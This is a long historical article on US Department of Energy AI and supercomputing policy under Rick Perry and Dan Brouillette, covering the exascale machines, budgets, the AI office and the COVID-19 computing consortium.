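# Rick Perry and Dan Brouillette on artificial intelligence at the US Department of Energy

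## The department's supercomputers and the push for exascale, 2017–2019

Rick Perry and then Dan Brouillette led the US Department of Energy (DOE) from March 2017 to January 2021. During those years, DOE first treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a department-wide priority. Perry, a former governor of Texas who had once run for president on a promise to abolish the department, was secretary until December 2019. Brouillette, who had worked at the department under George W. Bush and then in business, became Perry's deputy in August 2017 and later succeeded him. Under them, DOE ordered three of the fastest computers in the world, founded an AI office in September 2019 and, in 2020, gave researchers time on its machines to study COVID-19. The computers came first and cost far more than anything else the department did for AI.

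### Why an energy department owns supercomputers

The Department of Energy (DOE) sets energy policy, funds much of the country's research in the physical sciences, and maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The mission statement in its *FY2021 Budget in Brief* (2020) begins with national security, ahead of energy. Most of the research happens at 17 national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them for the government.

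Nuclear weapons are the older reason for the department's supercomputers. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE, has to judge without test explosions whether ageing warheads would still work. Its physicists rely heavily on simulation, which they check against data from the old tests and from laboratory experiments. Computing is a small part of NNSA's weapons work. Congress approved $12.5 billion for that work in fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2020).

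DOE's Office of Science buys computers for researchers from universities, companies and other agencies, who compete for time on them. Barbara Helland, who ran the office's computing program, told its advisers in September 2018 that the latest call for large projects had drawn 125 proposals, requesting more than twice the time available. University researchers led 58 percent of them. The work she described ranged from a simulation of a working nuclear reactor in Tennessee to a search for the genes behind a disease (Helland 2018, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*).

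### Petaflops, exaflops and "AI" speed

A supercomputer joins thousands of processors to work on one problem, an approach called high-performance computing (HPC). Engineers measure its speed in flops, the number of arithmetic operations it performs each second on numbers with a decimal point. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand times as many, or 10^18. An "exascale" computer reaches at least one exaflop.

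Summit, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee unveiled in June 2018, had a peak rating of 200 petaflops. At that rate, a simulation that needs 10^23 operations would have taken 10^23 ÷ (2 × 10^17) = 500,000 seconds, a little under six days. A one-exaflop machine would finish it in 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours. Real programs run below peak, so the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, uses measured speed on a standard test that solves a very large set of linear equations. Summit ranked first with about 149 petaflops on that test.

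But Helland also rated Summit at 3.3 exaops "for data analytics and artificial intelligence", more than sixteen times its rating for simulation. Both ratings are correct because they refer to different kinds of arithmetic.

Computer simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, known as double precision, which gives about sixteen significant digits. A simulation runs in very many small time steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can accumulate. Training a neural network requires less precision. The program adjusts millions of weights a little at a time and estimates each adjustment from a random sample of the data, so every step is already approximate. Numbers of 16 bits, with about three significant digits, are precise enough for most of these steps. They take a quarter of the memory and far less circuitry, so a chip can process many more of them at once.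 Summit's Nvidia processors had special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic.

Whether a computer counts as "exascale" depends on the numerical precision used. In 2018 an Oak Ridge team used mixed precision to reach 1.88 exaops on Summit while comparing genomes. The Department of Energy told Congress in its *FY 2020 Congressional Budget Request* (2019) that the team "broke the Exascale barrier". No machine on the TOP500 list, which uses a double-precision standard, reached exascale by that standard until 2022.

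### Perry's case for exascale

When Perry took office, the fastest American computer was Oak Ridge's Titan, at 18 petaflops. By April 2018 it ranked fifth in the world, and China had the top two machines, at 93 and 34 petaflops, according to Physics Today's *DOE steps further toward exascale computing*. In *The Future Is in Supercomputers*, which CNN published on 3 May 2018 and the White House also posted, Perry wrote that the United States used to lead but had fallen behind China, Switzerland and Japan. He argued that the country had the brainpower and money to recover and needed only "the will to do it".

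He added that an exascale computer would be 10 to 20 times faster than the best machine in the world and 50 to 100 times more powerful than the best in the United States. The lower ends of both ranges were right at the time, since 1,000 petaflops is about 11 times the 93 petaflops of the world's best machine and about 56 times the 18 petaflops of the best US machine. But Summit arrived the next month, and an exaflop was only five times its peak. In DOE's budget for fiscal 2018, the goal was a fifty-fold increase over existing machines. By its computing budget for fiscal 2021, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research* (2020), the goal was five times Summit.

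Most of the article is about medicine. A typical cancer study needs more than 8 million measurements from a single tumor, Perry wrote, and DOE was already working with the National Cancer Institute and the Department of Veterans Affairs to use such data. Another example came from Geoff Manley, a brain-injury specialist at the University of California, San Francisco. Processing a patient's brain images took days, too long to help the patient, and an exascale computer could do it in two and a half minutes. Even if "days" meant only two, that would be a speedup of more than 1,100, but Perry promised at most a hundredfold gain over Titan. Either the images were being processed on a computer much smaller than Titan, or better software would have to provide the rest of the speedup.

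In the article, Perry mentioned national security only in passing and nuclear weapons not at all, though one of the three machines was for NNSA. He also didn't mention artificial intelligence. DOE had listed both nuclear security and AI among the uses of the new computers a month earlier, so he was presumably choosing his examples for a general audience. Still, his public case for the machines in the spring of 2018 was based on international rank and medicine.

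### What Perry inherited and what he ordered

The exascale program was already under way when Perry arrived. eWeek's *Obama Requests $126M for Exascale Supercomputing Projects* reported the Obama administration's request to Congress for the 2012 budget, and in 2011 the Office of Science and NNSA signed an agreement to do the research together. ASCAC, the committee of outside experts that advises the Office of Science on computing, endorsed the department's plan in 2015, and the formal Exascale Computing Initiative began in fiscal 2016. In 2014 Obama's DOE also ordered Summit, the computer that put the United States back in first place in June 2018. In 2015 it ordered a first version of Aurora, a 180-petaflop machine that Intel was to deliver to Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in 2018.

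The exascale effort sped up and grew under Perry. The target for the first American exascale machine moved up from 2023 to 2021 during Trump's first year, according to The Next Platform's *US Exascale Efforts Benefit in FY 2019 Budget*. Nextgov's *U.S. commits $250M to spur supercomputing speeds* (2017) reported that on 15 June 2017 Perry announced $258 million for six computer makers to develop the processors, memory and connections such a machine would need. That month he also authorized DOE to replace the planned 180-petaflop Aurora with an exascale version to be built by 2021.

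The Department of Energy called for bids on the other machines on 9 April 2018. *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018) asked for at least two designs, at $400 million to $600 million each, for Oak Ridge and for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. DOE expected the machines between 2021 and 2023 and allowed for a third machine or an upgrade at Argonne. It also wanted Oak Ridge's computer to differ in architecture from Aurora, so that a problem with one supplier's technology would not cause both to fail.

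DOE announced the three contracts in March, May and August of 2019. Frontier's price was slightly above the range in the call, and DOE never bought the third machine covered by the call.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main suppliers | Contract value | Promised for | First result above one exaflop | TOP500 rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel, Cray | over $500 million | 2021 | May 2024 (1.012 exaflops) | 4th |
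| Frontier | Oak Ridge | Cray, AMD | over $600 million | 2021 | May 2022 (1.102 exaflops) | 3rd |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | Cray | $600 million | late 2022 | November 2024 (1.742 exaflops) | 2nd |

### The money, and Perry's 45 percent

US fiscal years begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so Perry's first full budget was for fiscal 2018. Exascale money came through both NNSA and the Office of Science. The second column below gives their combined funding, and the third gives the part that went to Helland's computing program.

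| Fiscal year | Exascale, whole department | Exascale, Office of Science computing program |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $260–287 million | $164.0 million |
| 2018 | $508 million (requested) | $377.5 million |
| 2019 | $636 million | $472.7 million |
| 2020 | $809 million (requested) | $463.7 million |
| 2021 | $710 million (requested) | $438.9 million (requested) |

The 2017 figure is a range because sources differ. The Next Platform's figures imply $260 million, while HPCwire's *The Meaning of the FY18 Exascale Request* (2017) described the $508 million request as a 77 percent rise, which implies $287 million. From either starting figure, the annual sum more than doubled in two years. The computing program's part declined later, after DOE had finished paying the six computer makers for their development work and the laboratories had mostly prepared their buildings, so the decline does not indicate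 lost interest. Of the $710 million for 2021, $475 million was for the Office of Science, leaving $235 million for NNSA.

Perry said in an interview with Fox Business that the country had been in "about third place" on supercomputers and that the administration had since "increased funding by 45 percent". He did not say from what base. The closest match is the Office of Science's whole computing program, which by Helland's figures grew 44.6 percent, from $647.0 million in fiscal 2017 to $935.5 million in fiscal 2019.

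The figure is accurate for the program as a whole, but it greatly understates the growth in exascale funding, which nearly tripled over the same two years. Perry's administration wanted more supercomputing, but Congress gave the program more than the White House requested each year. For 2018, the White House requested $722.0 million and Congress gave $810.0 million. For 2019, it requested $899.0 million and Congress gave $935.5 million. If Congress had granted only the 2019 request, the two-year rise would have been 39 percent. For 2020, the administration proposed a small cut to $920.9 million, but Congress raised funding to $980.0 million.

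"Third place" is fair for June 2017 if one counts countries, because two Chinese machines and a Swiss one then ranked ahead of Titan. Perry also told his interviewer that "whoever gets the quantum computing first wins". Quantum computers are a different and much less mature technology, and none of the three exascale machines is one. The computing program spent $33.7 million on quantum research in fiscal 2019, about a fourteenth of what it spent on exascale.

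### What arrived, and when

Perry wrote in 2018 that Aurora would come online by 2021 as the fastest supercomputer in the world. In its budget for fiscal 2021, DOE still expected to install it that year and begin early scientific work. In the summer of 2020, Intel disclosed serious delays in the manufacturing process it had planned to use for Aurora's main processors. Workers didn't finish installing the machine until June 2023. Aurora passed one exaflop in May 2024 but has never ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer. It opened to researchers generally in January 2025, more than three years late.

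Frontier did much better. Oak Ridge received the hardware in 2021, and in May 2022 the machine became the first on the TOP500 to exceed one exaflop, within the 2021–2022 window that DOE had given Congress. The decision to buy two different architectures helped, because Frontier used AMD processors and Intel's troubles did not affect it. El Capitan, which does classified work on the weapons stockpile, topped the list in November 2024, about two years after its contracted delivery date.

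The United States held first place, as Perry wanted, until Japan's Fugaku displaced Summit in June 2020. Frontier regained the position for the United States in 2022, and El Capitan kept it. As TOP500 pointed out, the three fastest computers on its June 2025 list were the three that DOE had contracted for in 2019, all at DOE laboratories.

That lead ended in June 2026, when a previously unlisted Chinese computer called LineShine entered the ranking at 2.198 exaflops. El Capitan is now second, at 1.809 exaflops, with Frontier third and Aurora fourth. The top ten did not change in the November 2026 edition, according to TOP500 (2026). LineShine is the first Chinese machine to lead since 2017. However, the ranking covers only computers whose owners submit results, and China may well have others.

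The order is different at lower precision. El Capitan comes first on a mixed-precision test with 16.7 exaflops, and Aurora, at 11.6, is slightly ahead of Frontier, at 11.4, according to the Russian publisher Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). Most of the world's AI computing now happens elsewhere. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five American technology companies owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025.

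## Rick Perry's case for AI and the founding of the AI office, 2019

In 2018 Perry argued for new supercomputers without mentioning artificial intelligence. That began to change with a presidential order, and by November 2019 he was comparing AI to the atomic bomb.

### Executive Order 13859

On 11 February 2019 Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* (2019) and with it launched the American AI Initiative, the federal government's policy on AI. These were its main instructions to agencies:

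| Area | Instruction | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Agencies that fund research must treat AI as a priority from fiscal 2020 and report which programs the priority covers | No sum of money |
| Data | All agencies must look for ways to give outside AI researchers better access to federal data and models | Privacy, security and confidentiality |
| Computing | Six agencies, including DOE, must give AI work priority on their supercomputers | "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law" |
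| Standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology must write a plan for federal work on AI standards within 180 days | A plan only |
| Workforce | Agencies that give education grants must consider AI a priority in fellowships and service programs | Existing programs only |

Another section called for a plan, possibly classified, to protect the American lead in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Trump's order provided no money. Each agency head had to budget whatever was "appropriate for this prioritization", and carrying out the order depended on what Congress appropriated.

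The computing instruction mattered most to DOE, which owned the largest machines. Trump told the six agency heads to "prioritize the allocation of high-performance computing resources for AI-related applications". He named one method, which was to give AI projects more of the discretionary time, the hours that an agency or laboratory hands out itself instead of through open competition. Agencies could also use "any other appropriate mechanisms". The wording was loose enough that a laboratory could probably have justified giving AI no extra hours.

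In a statement that DOE published with the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Perry said President Trump's order on AI gave his department "a mandate" to use its computers to speed up AI research. He expected the results to help in areas including oil and gas exploration, power grid management and precision medicine.

### An article, a summit and a partnership

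On 7 May CNBC published an article by Perry under a title saying it was time for America "to boost its dominance in artificial intelligence". He had argued for supercomputers by saying that the country had fallen behind and must catch up, but in AI the United States was already "the world leader", according to Trump's order. Perry was now asking for effort to keep a lead, which is harder to get people excited about, and by the autumn he was asking audiences to imagine losing it.

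DOE linked to the article again on 21 June, in *Secretary Perry Applauds President Trump's Action on A.I* (2019). The White House had just updated its plan for AI research, and Perry used the occasion to announce a summit solely on AI, to be held in Chicago that October. It would be the fourth of his InnovationXLab meetings, which introduced companies to the national laboratories.

In late August, Perry went to Lawrence Livermore to sign a memorandum of understanding with Sandy Weill, a former chief executive of Citigroup whose family foundation supports neuroscience in San Francisco. They agreed to apply DOE's AI and supercomputers to brain disorders. Perry had written about the same medical theme in his 2018 article, using the brain-injury specialist Geoff Manley as an example. Manley was among the partnership's supporters.

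Perry promised "groundbreaking AI research" in the Department of Energy's announcement, but according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy puts AI to biomedical use* (2019), the two sides would make any funding decisions separately and either could leave at any time. In his joint interview with Weill on Fox Business, Perry said the partnership was already finding "great answers to questions" about brain injury. His example was a device of Manley's that detects a concussion from a drop of blood, even when a scan shows nothing. Perry did not explain what AI or DOE's computers had to do with this blood test. In November, UCSF (2019), the San Francisco university where Manley works, still described the partnership as "exploring" the use of DOE's AI.

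### The office

Perry announced the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office on 6 September, in a fireside chat at a summit in California. Michael Kratsios, the federal government's chief technology officer, sat beside him and said he enjoyed working on AI because it was "extraordinarily non-partisan", as Nextgov's *Energy Unveils Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office* reported.

The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019) describes the new office as the "coordinating hub" for AI work across the department. Perry said it would "concentrate our existing efforts", arrange partnerships, and help American researchers get access to federal data, models and supercomputers. He took that last task almost directly from the executive order. DOE presented the office as part of Trump's call for a national strategy, but it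 was more Perry's own idea, since the order did not require any agency to create such an office.

The laboratories needed someone to coordinate their AI work. Each had its own projects, and the director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted more than a hundred that used AI there alone. Without coordination, one laboratory could easily spend a year building something another already had.

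DOE's announcement did not give the office's budget, staff size or director's name, or say whether it had authority over others in the department. A source told FedScoop that the office had nine detailees, employees on loan from elsewhere in the agency, and hoped for more "as resources become available" (*DOE creates an AI office to capitalize on the technology's 'Golden Age'*). The office reported to Paul Dabbar, the Under Secretary for Science.

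That line of command limited the AI office's authority from the start. Dabbar, to whom it reported, oversaw the Office of Science and its ten laboratories. The three nuclear weapons laboratories, including Livermore, belonged to NNSA, whose head was an under secretary of the same rank. The AI office could ask those laboratories about their AI work, but Dabbar could not order them to answer.

A week later DOE collected praise for the office in *What They Are Saying* (2019). Thirteen of the 17 laboratory directors welcomed it, as did Microsoft, Dell and the chip company Cerebras. Their praise is weak evidence, since DOE funds the laboratories and the companies had an obvious interest in selling to it. The statements from five members of Congress are a little more informative. Four were Republicans and the fifth was Bill Foster, a Democrat whose Illinois district includes Argonne, which gives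 some support to Kratsios's point about party. Another of the five, Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee, called the office a "facility", so he may not have known the details.

### Chicago and the "$50 million"

At the Chicago summit on 2 October, the Department of Energy (2019) announced "$50 million in new funding for AI research", but the two items it listed add up to at most $48 million. ARPA-E, the DOE agency that backs risky energy technologies, allotted up to $35 million to GEMINA, its program to make nuclear power plants cheaper and more flexible to operate and maintain. The Office of Science gave the other $13 million to five projects at nine institutions to improve AI as a scientific tool.

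Nearly three-quarters of the money was for running nuclear plants, which is a sensible use of AI but perhaps not what readers of the headline expected. The $48 million total was about a thirteenth of the department's exascale budget for fiscal 2019, and both parts came from established branches of DOE rather than the month-old AI office.

The other announcements at the summit were also practical. DOE opened an online directory where companies could find AI experts at the laboratories. Argonne joined a consortium that uses AI to choose which possible cancer drugs are worth making and testing. The National Energy Technology Laboratory and Siemens planned sensors that would predict how long the parts of a gas turbine will last. In 2019, most of the department's AI work used models that predict one useful thing from a lot of measurements.

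Perry's advisory board, a panel of outside experts, met in Chicago on the same day. *Secretary Perry Announces Members of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (2019) put advancing AI research first in its list of priorities. At Perry's request, the board set up a working group that month to study how DOE could "best apply artificial intelligence" to its missions and its own operations. Thomas Rosenbaum, the president of Caltech, and Samantha Ravich, a cybersecurity specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, led the group, according to the board's *SEAB AIML Report* (2020). It would have been more natural to commission the study before designing the office, but the group delivered its first findings in March 2020, when the office was six months old and Perry had left.

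### The speech of 5 November

Perry made his fullest case for AI at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the president. DOE published his prepared text as *Secretary Perry Addresses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Perry started from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs and from which DOE descends. He said the results would have been catastrophic if America's enemies had harnessed the atom first. In his view, the country now faced "a similar moment", an "epic race for AI supremacy" against nations with different ideas about freedom. He said China and Russia were striving to overtake the United States while crushing liberty at home and undermining other countries abroad, and that China was building "an AI surveillance state". He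 warned of what they would do if they won. America therefore had to win, he argued, and DOE could make much of the difference because it had the expertise and the world's two fastest computers, with three exascale machines on the way.

Perry had not mentioned nuclear weapons in his 2018 article, but he discussed them prominently before this audience. He said NNSA was using AI and supercomputers to simulate "next-generation weapons design" and to look after the existing stockpile without test explosions. It was also using AI to watch for nuclear tests and the spread of weapons elsewhere, while other parts of DOE were using it to protect the power grid from attack.

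He then predicted that exascale computing, AI and quantum computing would form a "technology triad", like the nuclear triad of land, sea and air forces. The comparison is poor because an enemy who destroys one part of the nuclear triad still has to face the others, whereas Perry's three technologies can't replace one another. Large AI models, for example, need big conventional computers to run on.

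Perry ended the speech with the benefits he expected from AI. He said the country was "about to" diagnose, treat and prevent traumatic brain injury on an unprecedented scale and end suicide among veterans, though veteran suicides continued. He also predicted that if America won the race, there would be an end to energy poverty, better earthquake forecasts, cures for intractable diseases, and crop yields high enough that children would no longer go hungry. He gave no dates and did not estimate how much AI would contribute to any of this.

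These benefits are also a weak reason to race other countries. A better crop or a new drug helps people whichever country invents it, and American patients would gain from a Chinese cure. With weapons and surveillance, one country's gain can be another's loss, so Perry's argument for coming first works for the security half of his speech, but for the other half he needed only an argument for doing the research.

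### How good is the Manhattan Project analogy?

The Manhattan Project was a secret program run by the Army, and the government paid for it and was its only customer. American AI in 2019 was mostly the work of companies that sold it to the public and published much of their research. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank that, like Perry, wanted the United States to lead in AI, called the country's corporations "a key comparative advantage". The Manhattan Project also had a clear endpoint, the first test explosion in July 1945, while AI has no obvious endpoint, and a country can lead one year and trail the next.

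Perry's own policies suggest that he understood this. They included fireside chats, a summit for business executives and an online directory of experts, all of which would have been incompatible with the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Trump's order also pushed agencies to open their data to outside researchers, within security limits.

The speech also simplifies the history. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was far from having a bomb, so the Manhattan Project was no longer in a race during its last months. The United States then held its lead for only four years before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

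There is still a decent case for the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The project depended on companies more than its reputation suggests. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The federal government supplied urgency and more money than any firm would have risked alone. In 2019 it was reasonable to think AI might need the same support, since the leading models were using more and more computing power and DOE had the most powerful computers. CNAS itself wanted federal spending on AI research to reach $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025. One could also believe, as Perry did, that coming second in any technology with serious military uses is dangerous, whoever builds it.

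The part about computers has aged badly because a handful of American companies have since bought most of the world's AI computing power with their own money. Washington still makes the argument about rivalry. Trump's 2025 order on the Genesis Mission, a DOE program for AI in science, again described the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). Perry's own advisers chose a different precedent, the space race, which took place in public. A heading in their first findings calls AI "the new SPACE RACE".

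### What Perry said about risk

In the November speech, the only dangers Perry described came from other countries, which might win or might use AI to oppress people. He did not discuss mistakes by AI systems, lost jobs, or the possibility that people might fail to control what they built. The executive order was broader, since it called for standards that would make AI "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" and for protecting privacy and civil liberties at home.

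In his farewell message to the Department of Energy, published in its newsletter *Accelerating American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (19 November 2019), Perry called the AI office "one of my proudest achievements" and hoped that people would adopt AI "swiftly, but wisely". He did not say what "wisely" would involve. At a conference in New York after he left office, he warned about misuse, but his example was foreign governments invading their citizens' privacy, according to InformationWeek's *Rick Perry and Breaking Down Hope vs. Hype at The AI Summit*.

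The only lesson Perry drew from the Manhattan Project was the importance of being first. He could also have cited a warning from a group of its scientists at the Chicago laboratory that later became Argonne. In June 1945 they wrote that a surprise attack with the bomb would set off an arms race.

### Perry's later views and his company

Perry still thinks the United States is in a race with China, but he now wants the country to win it with private data centers. In Fox News' *Rick Perry*, an interview about the public backlash against these centers, he argued that the country must keep building them, but more intelligently. He has a financial interest in them as a co-founder of Fermi, also known as Fermi America, which plans an enormous data center campus near Amarillo, Texas, with its own gas, nuclear, solar and battery power. The company may well explain his attention to data centers, but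 not his belief about China, which he was arguing years before he had the company. At the end of October 2026 he held about 16 million shares, worth roughly $41 million, down from about half a billion dollars a year earlier, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Rick Perry loses reelection to board of Fermi* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune report. His son Griffin held about 60 million shares. Fermi had struggled to find a major tenant and signed its first, the start-up TensorWave, only in August.

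On 30 October Perry failed to win reelection to Fermi's board. A week later his co-founder Toby Neugebauer, whom the company had removed as chief executive in April, announced in the press release *Fermi's Co-Founder and Largest Shareholder, Toby Neugebauer* that shareholders had "rejected Rick Perry". The company says that Perry won most of the votes cast but its bylaws require a majority of all shares, and that Neugebauer had broken an agreement to support him. Perry remains a director until shareholders elect a successor, and he can stand again.

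## Dan Brouillette's views on AI and the COVID-19 computing consortium, 2020

When Brouillette took over from Perry in December 2019, the AI office was three months old and had no permanent director. He kept the office and repeated many of Perry's phrases, but he talked less about China and more about how AI could help with the department's own paperwork. By March 2020, DOE had a more urgent use for its computers because of the pandemic.

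### Brouillette on AI, from Chicago to Congress

Both men spoke at the Chicago summit in October 2019. Perry told reporters that the country was in "a great competition", particularly with China, as TechTarget's *Energy secretary Rick Perry touts U.S. government AI efforts* reported. Brouillette, still his deputy, discussed the department's plans on stage with Michael Kratsios, according to the Department of Energy's *InnovationXLab* (2019). In the department's announcement, he said of companies and laboratories that there was "no limit to what the two can do together".

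Brouillette said more a week later, in a signed message in an AI newsletter from the Department of Energy (2019). As a former Ford executive, he looked forward to fewer traffic jams and better planning for automated vehicles. But he wrote that "perhaps the biggest game-changer of all" would be for the federal government to use AI to cut its own waste, fraud and duplicated work. This promise was much less dramatic than Perry's to end childhood hunger, but it is easier to check, since a department can measure how long a permit takes before and after it adopts AI.

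As secretary, Brouillette opened the first newsletter of 2020 from the Department of Energy (2020) by comparing AI to electricity, which had transformed American life a century earlier. He counted more than 600 AI projects at DOE and its laboratories. He also proposed using AI within DOE for buying and contracting, for permit reviews, and at the Power Marketing Administrations, four DOE agencies that sell electricity, mostly from federal dams. Brouillette wanted DOE to become "a world-leading enterprise" in the research, development, delivery and adoption of AI. Perry had used nearly the same words in his November speech, and the same staff probably drafted both texts.

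On 4 February, Under Secretary Paul Dabbar swore in Cheryl Ingstad as the AI office's first director. Ingstad was an Army veteran who had worked in defense intelligence and then at the manufacturer 3M. Nextgov's *Energy Names Inaugural Director of New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office* (2020) quoted a statement from Brouillette, who repeated the comparison with electricity and said DOE had "the power and the obligation" to make sure AI was "a force for good". He had also used the phrase "a force for good" in January, and he did not say either time what the obligation required.

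On 27 February, Brouillette defended the president's budget before a House subcommittee. In *Testimony of Secretary Dan Brouillette* (2020), he asked for over $250 million for AI across the department and listed practical uses. NNSA analysts, for example, were using AI to sort sensor data for signs of nuclear proliferation, and other offices would use it to monitor stored carbon dioxide and detect attacks on the power grid. He said the United States had to lead in technology to keep its competitive advantage, a milder form of Perry's argument. He did not mention China in connection with AI.

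Parts of that budget were hard to reconcile with what the two men had promised. Brouillette asked Congress to abolish ARPA-E, the agency behind most of the AI funding that DOE had announced in Chicago, but Congress kept it. He also proposed selling the transmission lines of the Power Marketing Administrations, about a month after promising to make those agencies more efficient with AI. The White House had made both proposals before, so they may reflect the administration's views on government spending more than Brouillette's views on AI.

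### Nuclear ethics at Carnegie Mellon

Brouillette discussed AI on 22 September 2020 in a public conversation with Kratsios at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Asked about ethics, he recalled that DOE had faced equally serious questions when developing nuclear technology, according to Nextgov's *Agencies Should Consider the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Brouillette used that history to discuss whether a technology might do harm, whereas Perry had used it to argue for being first.

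Brouillette said that when he thought about ethics he tended to think of "bad results", but that AI seemed to have positive aspects "on the ethics front" as well, and that exploring them might speed up adoption. He may have meant that withholding a useful technology can also be wrong. That is a reasonable argument, and one that cautious regulators can forget, but he gave no example. To his credit, he admitted, "I haven't thought this through with great depth", though eight months earlier he had written that DOE was "now organized" to ensure that AI did good.

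Kratsios wanted agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of AI regulations, as they must for other regulations. Brouillette returned to the subject of using AI inside the government and credited the idea to Perry, who had asked him, "are we going to apply this to ourselves?" His favorite theme therefore came partly from Perry, who had said much less about it in public.

He also praised the laboratories' early work on COVID-19. Simonton (2020) quoted him in *U.S. officials meet at CMU to discuss artificial intelligence* as saying he was "absolutely stunned" by how quickly they had analyzed research and given doctors a head start in finding drugs, and that AI had been "absolutely key".

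Since leaving office, Brouillette has talked about AI mainly as a source of demand for electricity. In a talk at the University of Texas, he cited AI and data centers as reasons for an energy "emergency" and predicted that the country would be 25 to 30 gigawatts short by 2030, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Former U.S. Energy Secretary Warns of ‘Energy Emergency’*. At a conference in Italy in February 2025, he put the shortage at 25 gigawatts before counting the boom in data centers, so it is unclear how much of the shortage he blames on AI. Robb, in *Trump’s Former Energy Secretary Predicts How the Energy Market Will Transform*, reported that Brouillette expected data centers to bring their own power, from natural gas first and nuclear later. Gas plants are quicker to build, as he said, but Baker Hughes, which hosted the conference, makes gas turbines, and he had run Sempra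 Infrastructure, a gas exporter.

### How the COVID-19 consortium started

The idea for the consortium came from IBM. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), who helped run it, describe its origins in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*. On 11 and 12 March 2020, as the pandemic accelerated in the United States, IBM and others in supercomputing began discussing how to help. Several organizations were already offering computer time, but each had its own arrangements. Dario Gil, the head of IBM Research, wanted a single place where any COVID-19 researcher could request time on any machine.

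IBM proposed the consortium to DOE's laboratories over the weekend of 14 and 15 March. On 17 March Gil took the proposal to Kratsios at the White House, who assigned a member of his staff to it and brought in Dabbar. Dabbar put Barbara Helland at the Office of Science and Thuc Hoang, her counterpart at NNSA, in charge of organizing DOE's side. The National Science Foundation (NSF) joined the same week and supplied the part that would have taken longest to build, an online system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year.

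President Trump announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on the evening of 22 March. Its members had agreed, in a short statement rather than a signed contract, to provide computers and expertise free, at their own risk and without liability to one another.

### From proposal to machine

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply through the website, which opened on 23 March. Scientists from many organizations reviewed each proposal. They asked whether the work could help against COVID-19, whether the method was feasible, whether it needed a supercomputer, and whether the team knew how to use one. They also checked the estimate of computing time.

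Proposals that passed went to a second committee of representatives of the computers' owners, which matched each project to a machine. Applicants could name the machine they wanted, which helped if their software already ran on it. The researcher then signed the host's usual access agreement. The organizers had expected this step to be slow, but it typically took a day or two.

Researchers paid nothing to use the consortium's computers. Companies and universities donated their share, and taxpayers had already bought DOE's machines. Dabbar (2020), in *Running with the Speed of Science in the Race Against COVID-19*, put the commercial value of the resources on offer at more than $1 billion. Nobody has a good figure for what researchers used, because the consortium had no shared system for recording it. DOE's largest computers were already oversubscribed, so hours that went to COVID-19 came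 out of other research.

### Dabbar's role and Brouillette's

Dabbar led DOE's part in the consortium. The Department of Energy's *Q&A with Under Secretary Paul Dabbar* (2020) introduced him in that role a week after the launch. He co-chaired the consortium with Gil, who took over Dabbar's old post at DOE in 2025. Helland became the consortium's executive director.

Brouillette's visible role was to speak for the Department of Energy (DOE). In the department's *President Trump Announces New Effort to Unleash U.S. Supercomputing Resources* (2020), he said that the country had "regained its position as the dominant global force" in supercomputing under Trump and that DOE was eager to work with industry and scientists. Brase and colleagues thank Dabbar and Kratsios for their key roles but do not mention Brouillette.

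This was a normal division of labor between a secretary and an under secretary, and Brouillette had a collapse in oil prices to deal with that month. But AI and computing were never his main interest the way they were Dabbar's. When he first convened the advisory board whose AI study Perry had requested, on 12 March, the new task he gave it was to support the country's space mission, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Advisory Board Public Meeting* (2020). *U.S. Secretary of Energy Visits Carnegie Mellon* (Delaney and Greeman, 2020) describes Dabbar spending the Monday of a September visit to Pittsburgh on AI and quantum research with the university's faculty. Brouillette was at a Shell petrochemical plant that day and came to the campus on the Tuesday.

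### How large it became

The consortium grew fastest in its first three months.

| Date of count | Members | Projects | Petaflops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2020 | 13 | none yet | over 330, from 16 systems | Department of Energy |
| June 2020 | more than 40 | 63 | 483 | Dabbar |
| November 2021 | 43 | over 115 | over 600 | Brase and colleagues |
| February 2022 | 42 | 114 | 603 | Department of Energy |

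The small drop at the end probably reflects different ways of counting. Scientists submitted 100 proposals in the first seven weeks and about 100 more over the next year and a half.

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium's total of 603 petaflops overstates the computing power available to researchers. Its final list of resources included Oak Ridge's Summit at its full rating of 200 petaflops, although Summit was still doing other work. Another 89 came from the part of Japan's new Fugaku that its owners had opened early. Together, these two machines account for almost half of the total. The total measures the size of the computers that researchers could ask to use, and any one project got a small share.

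### Projects on the department's machines

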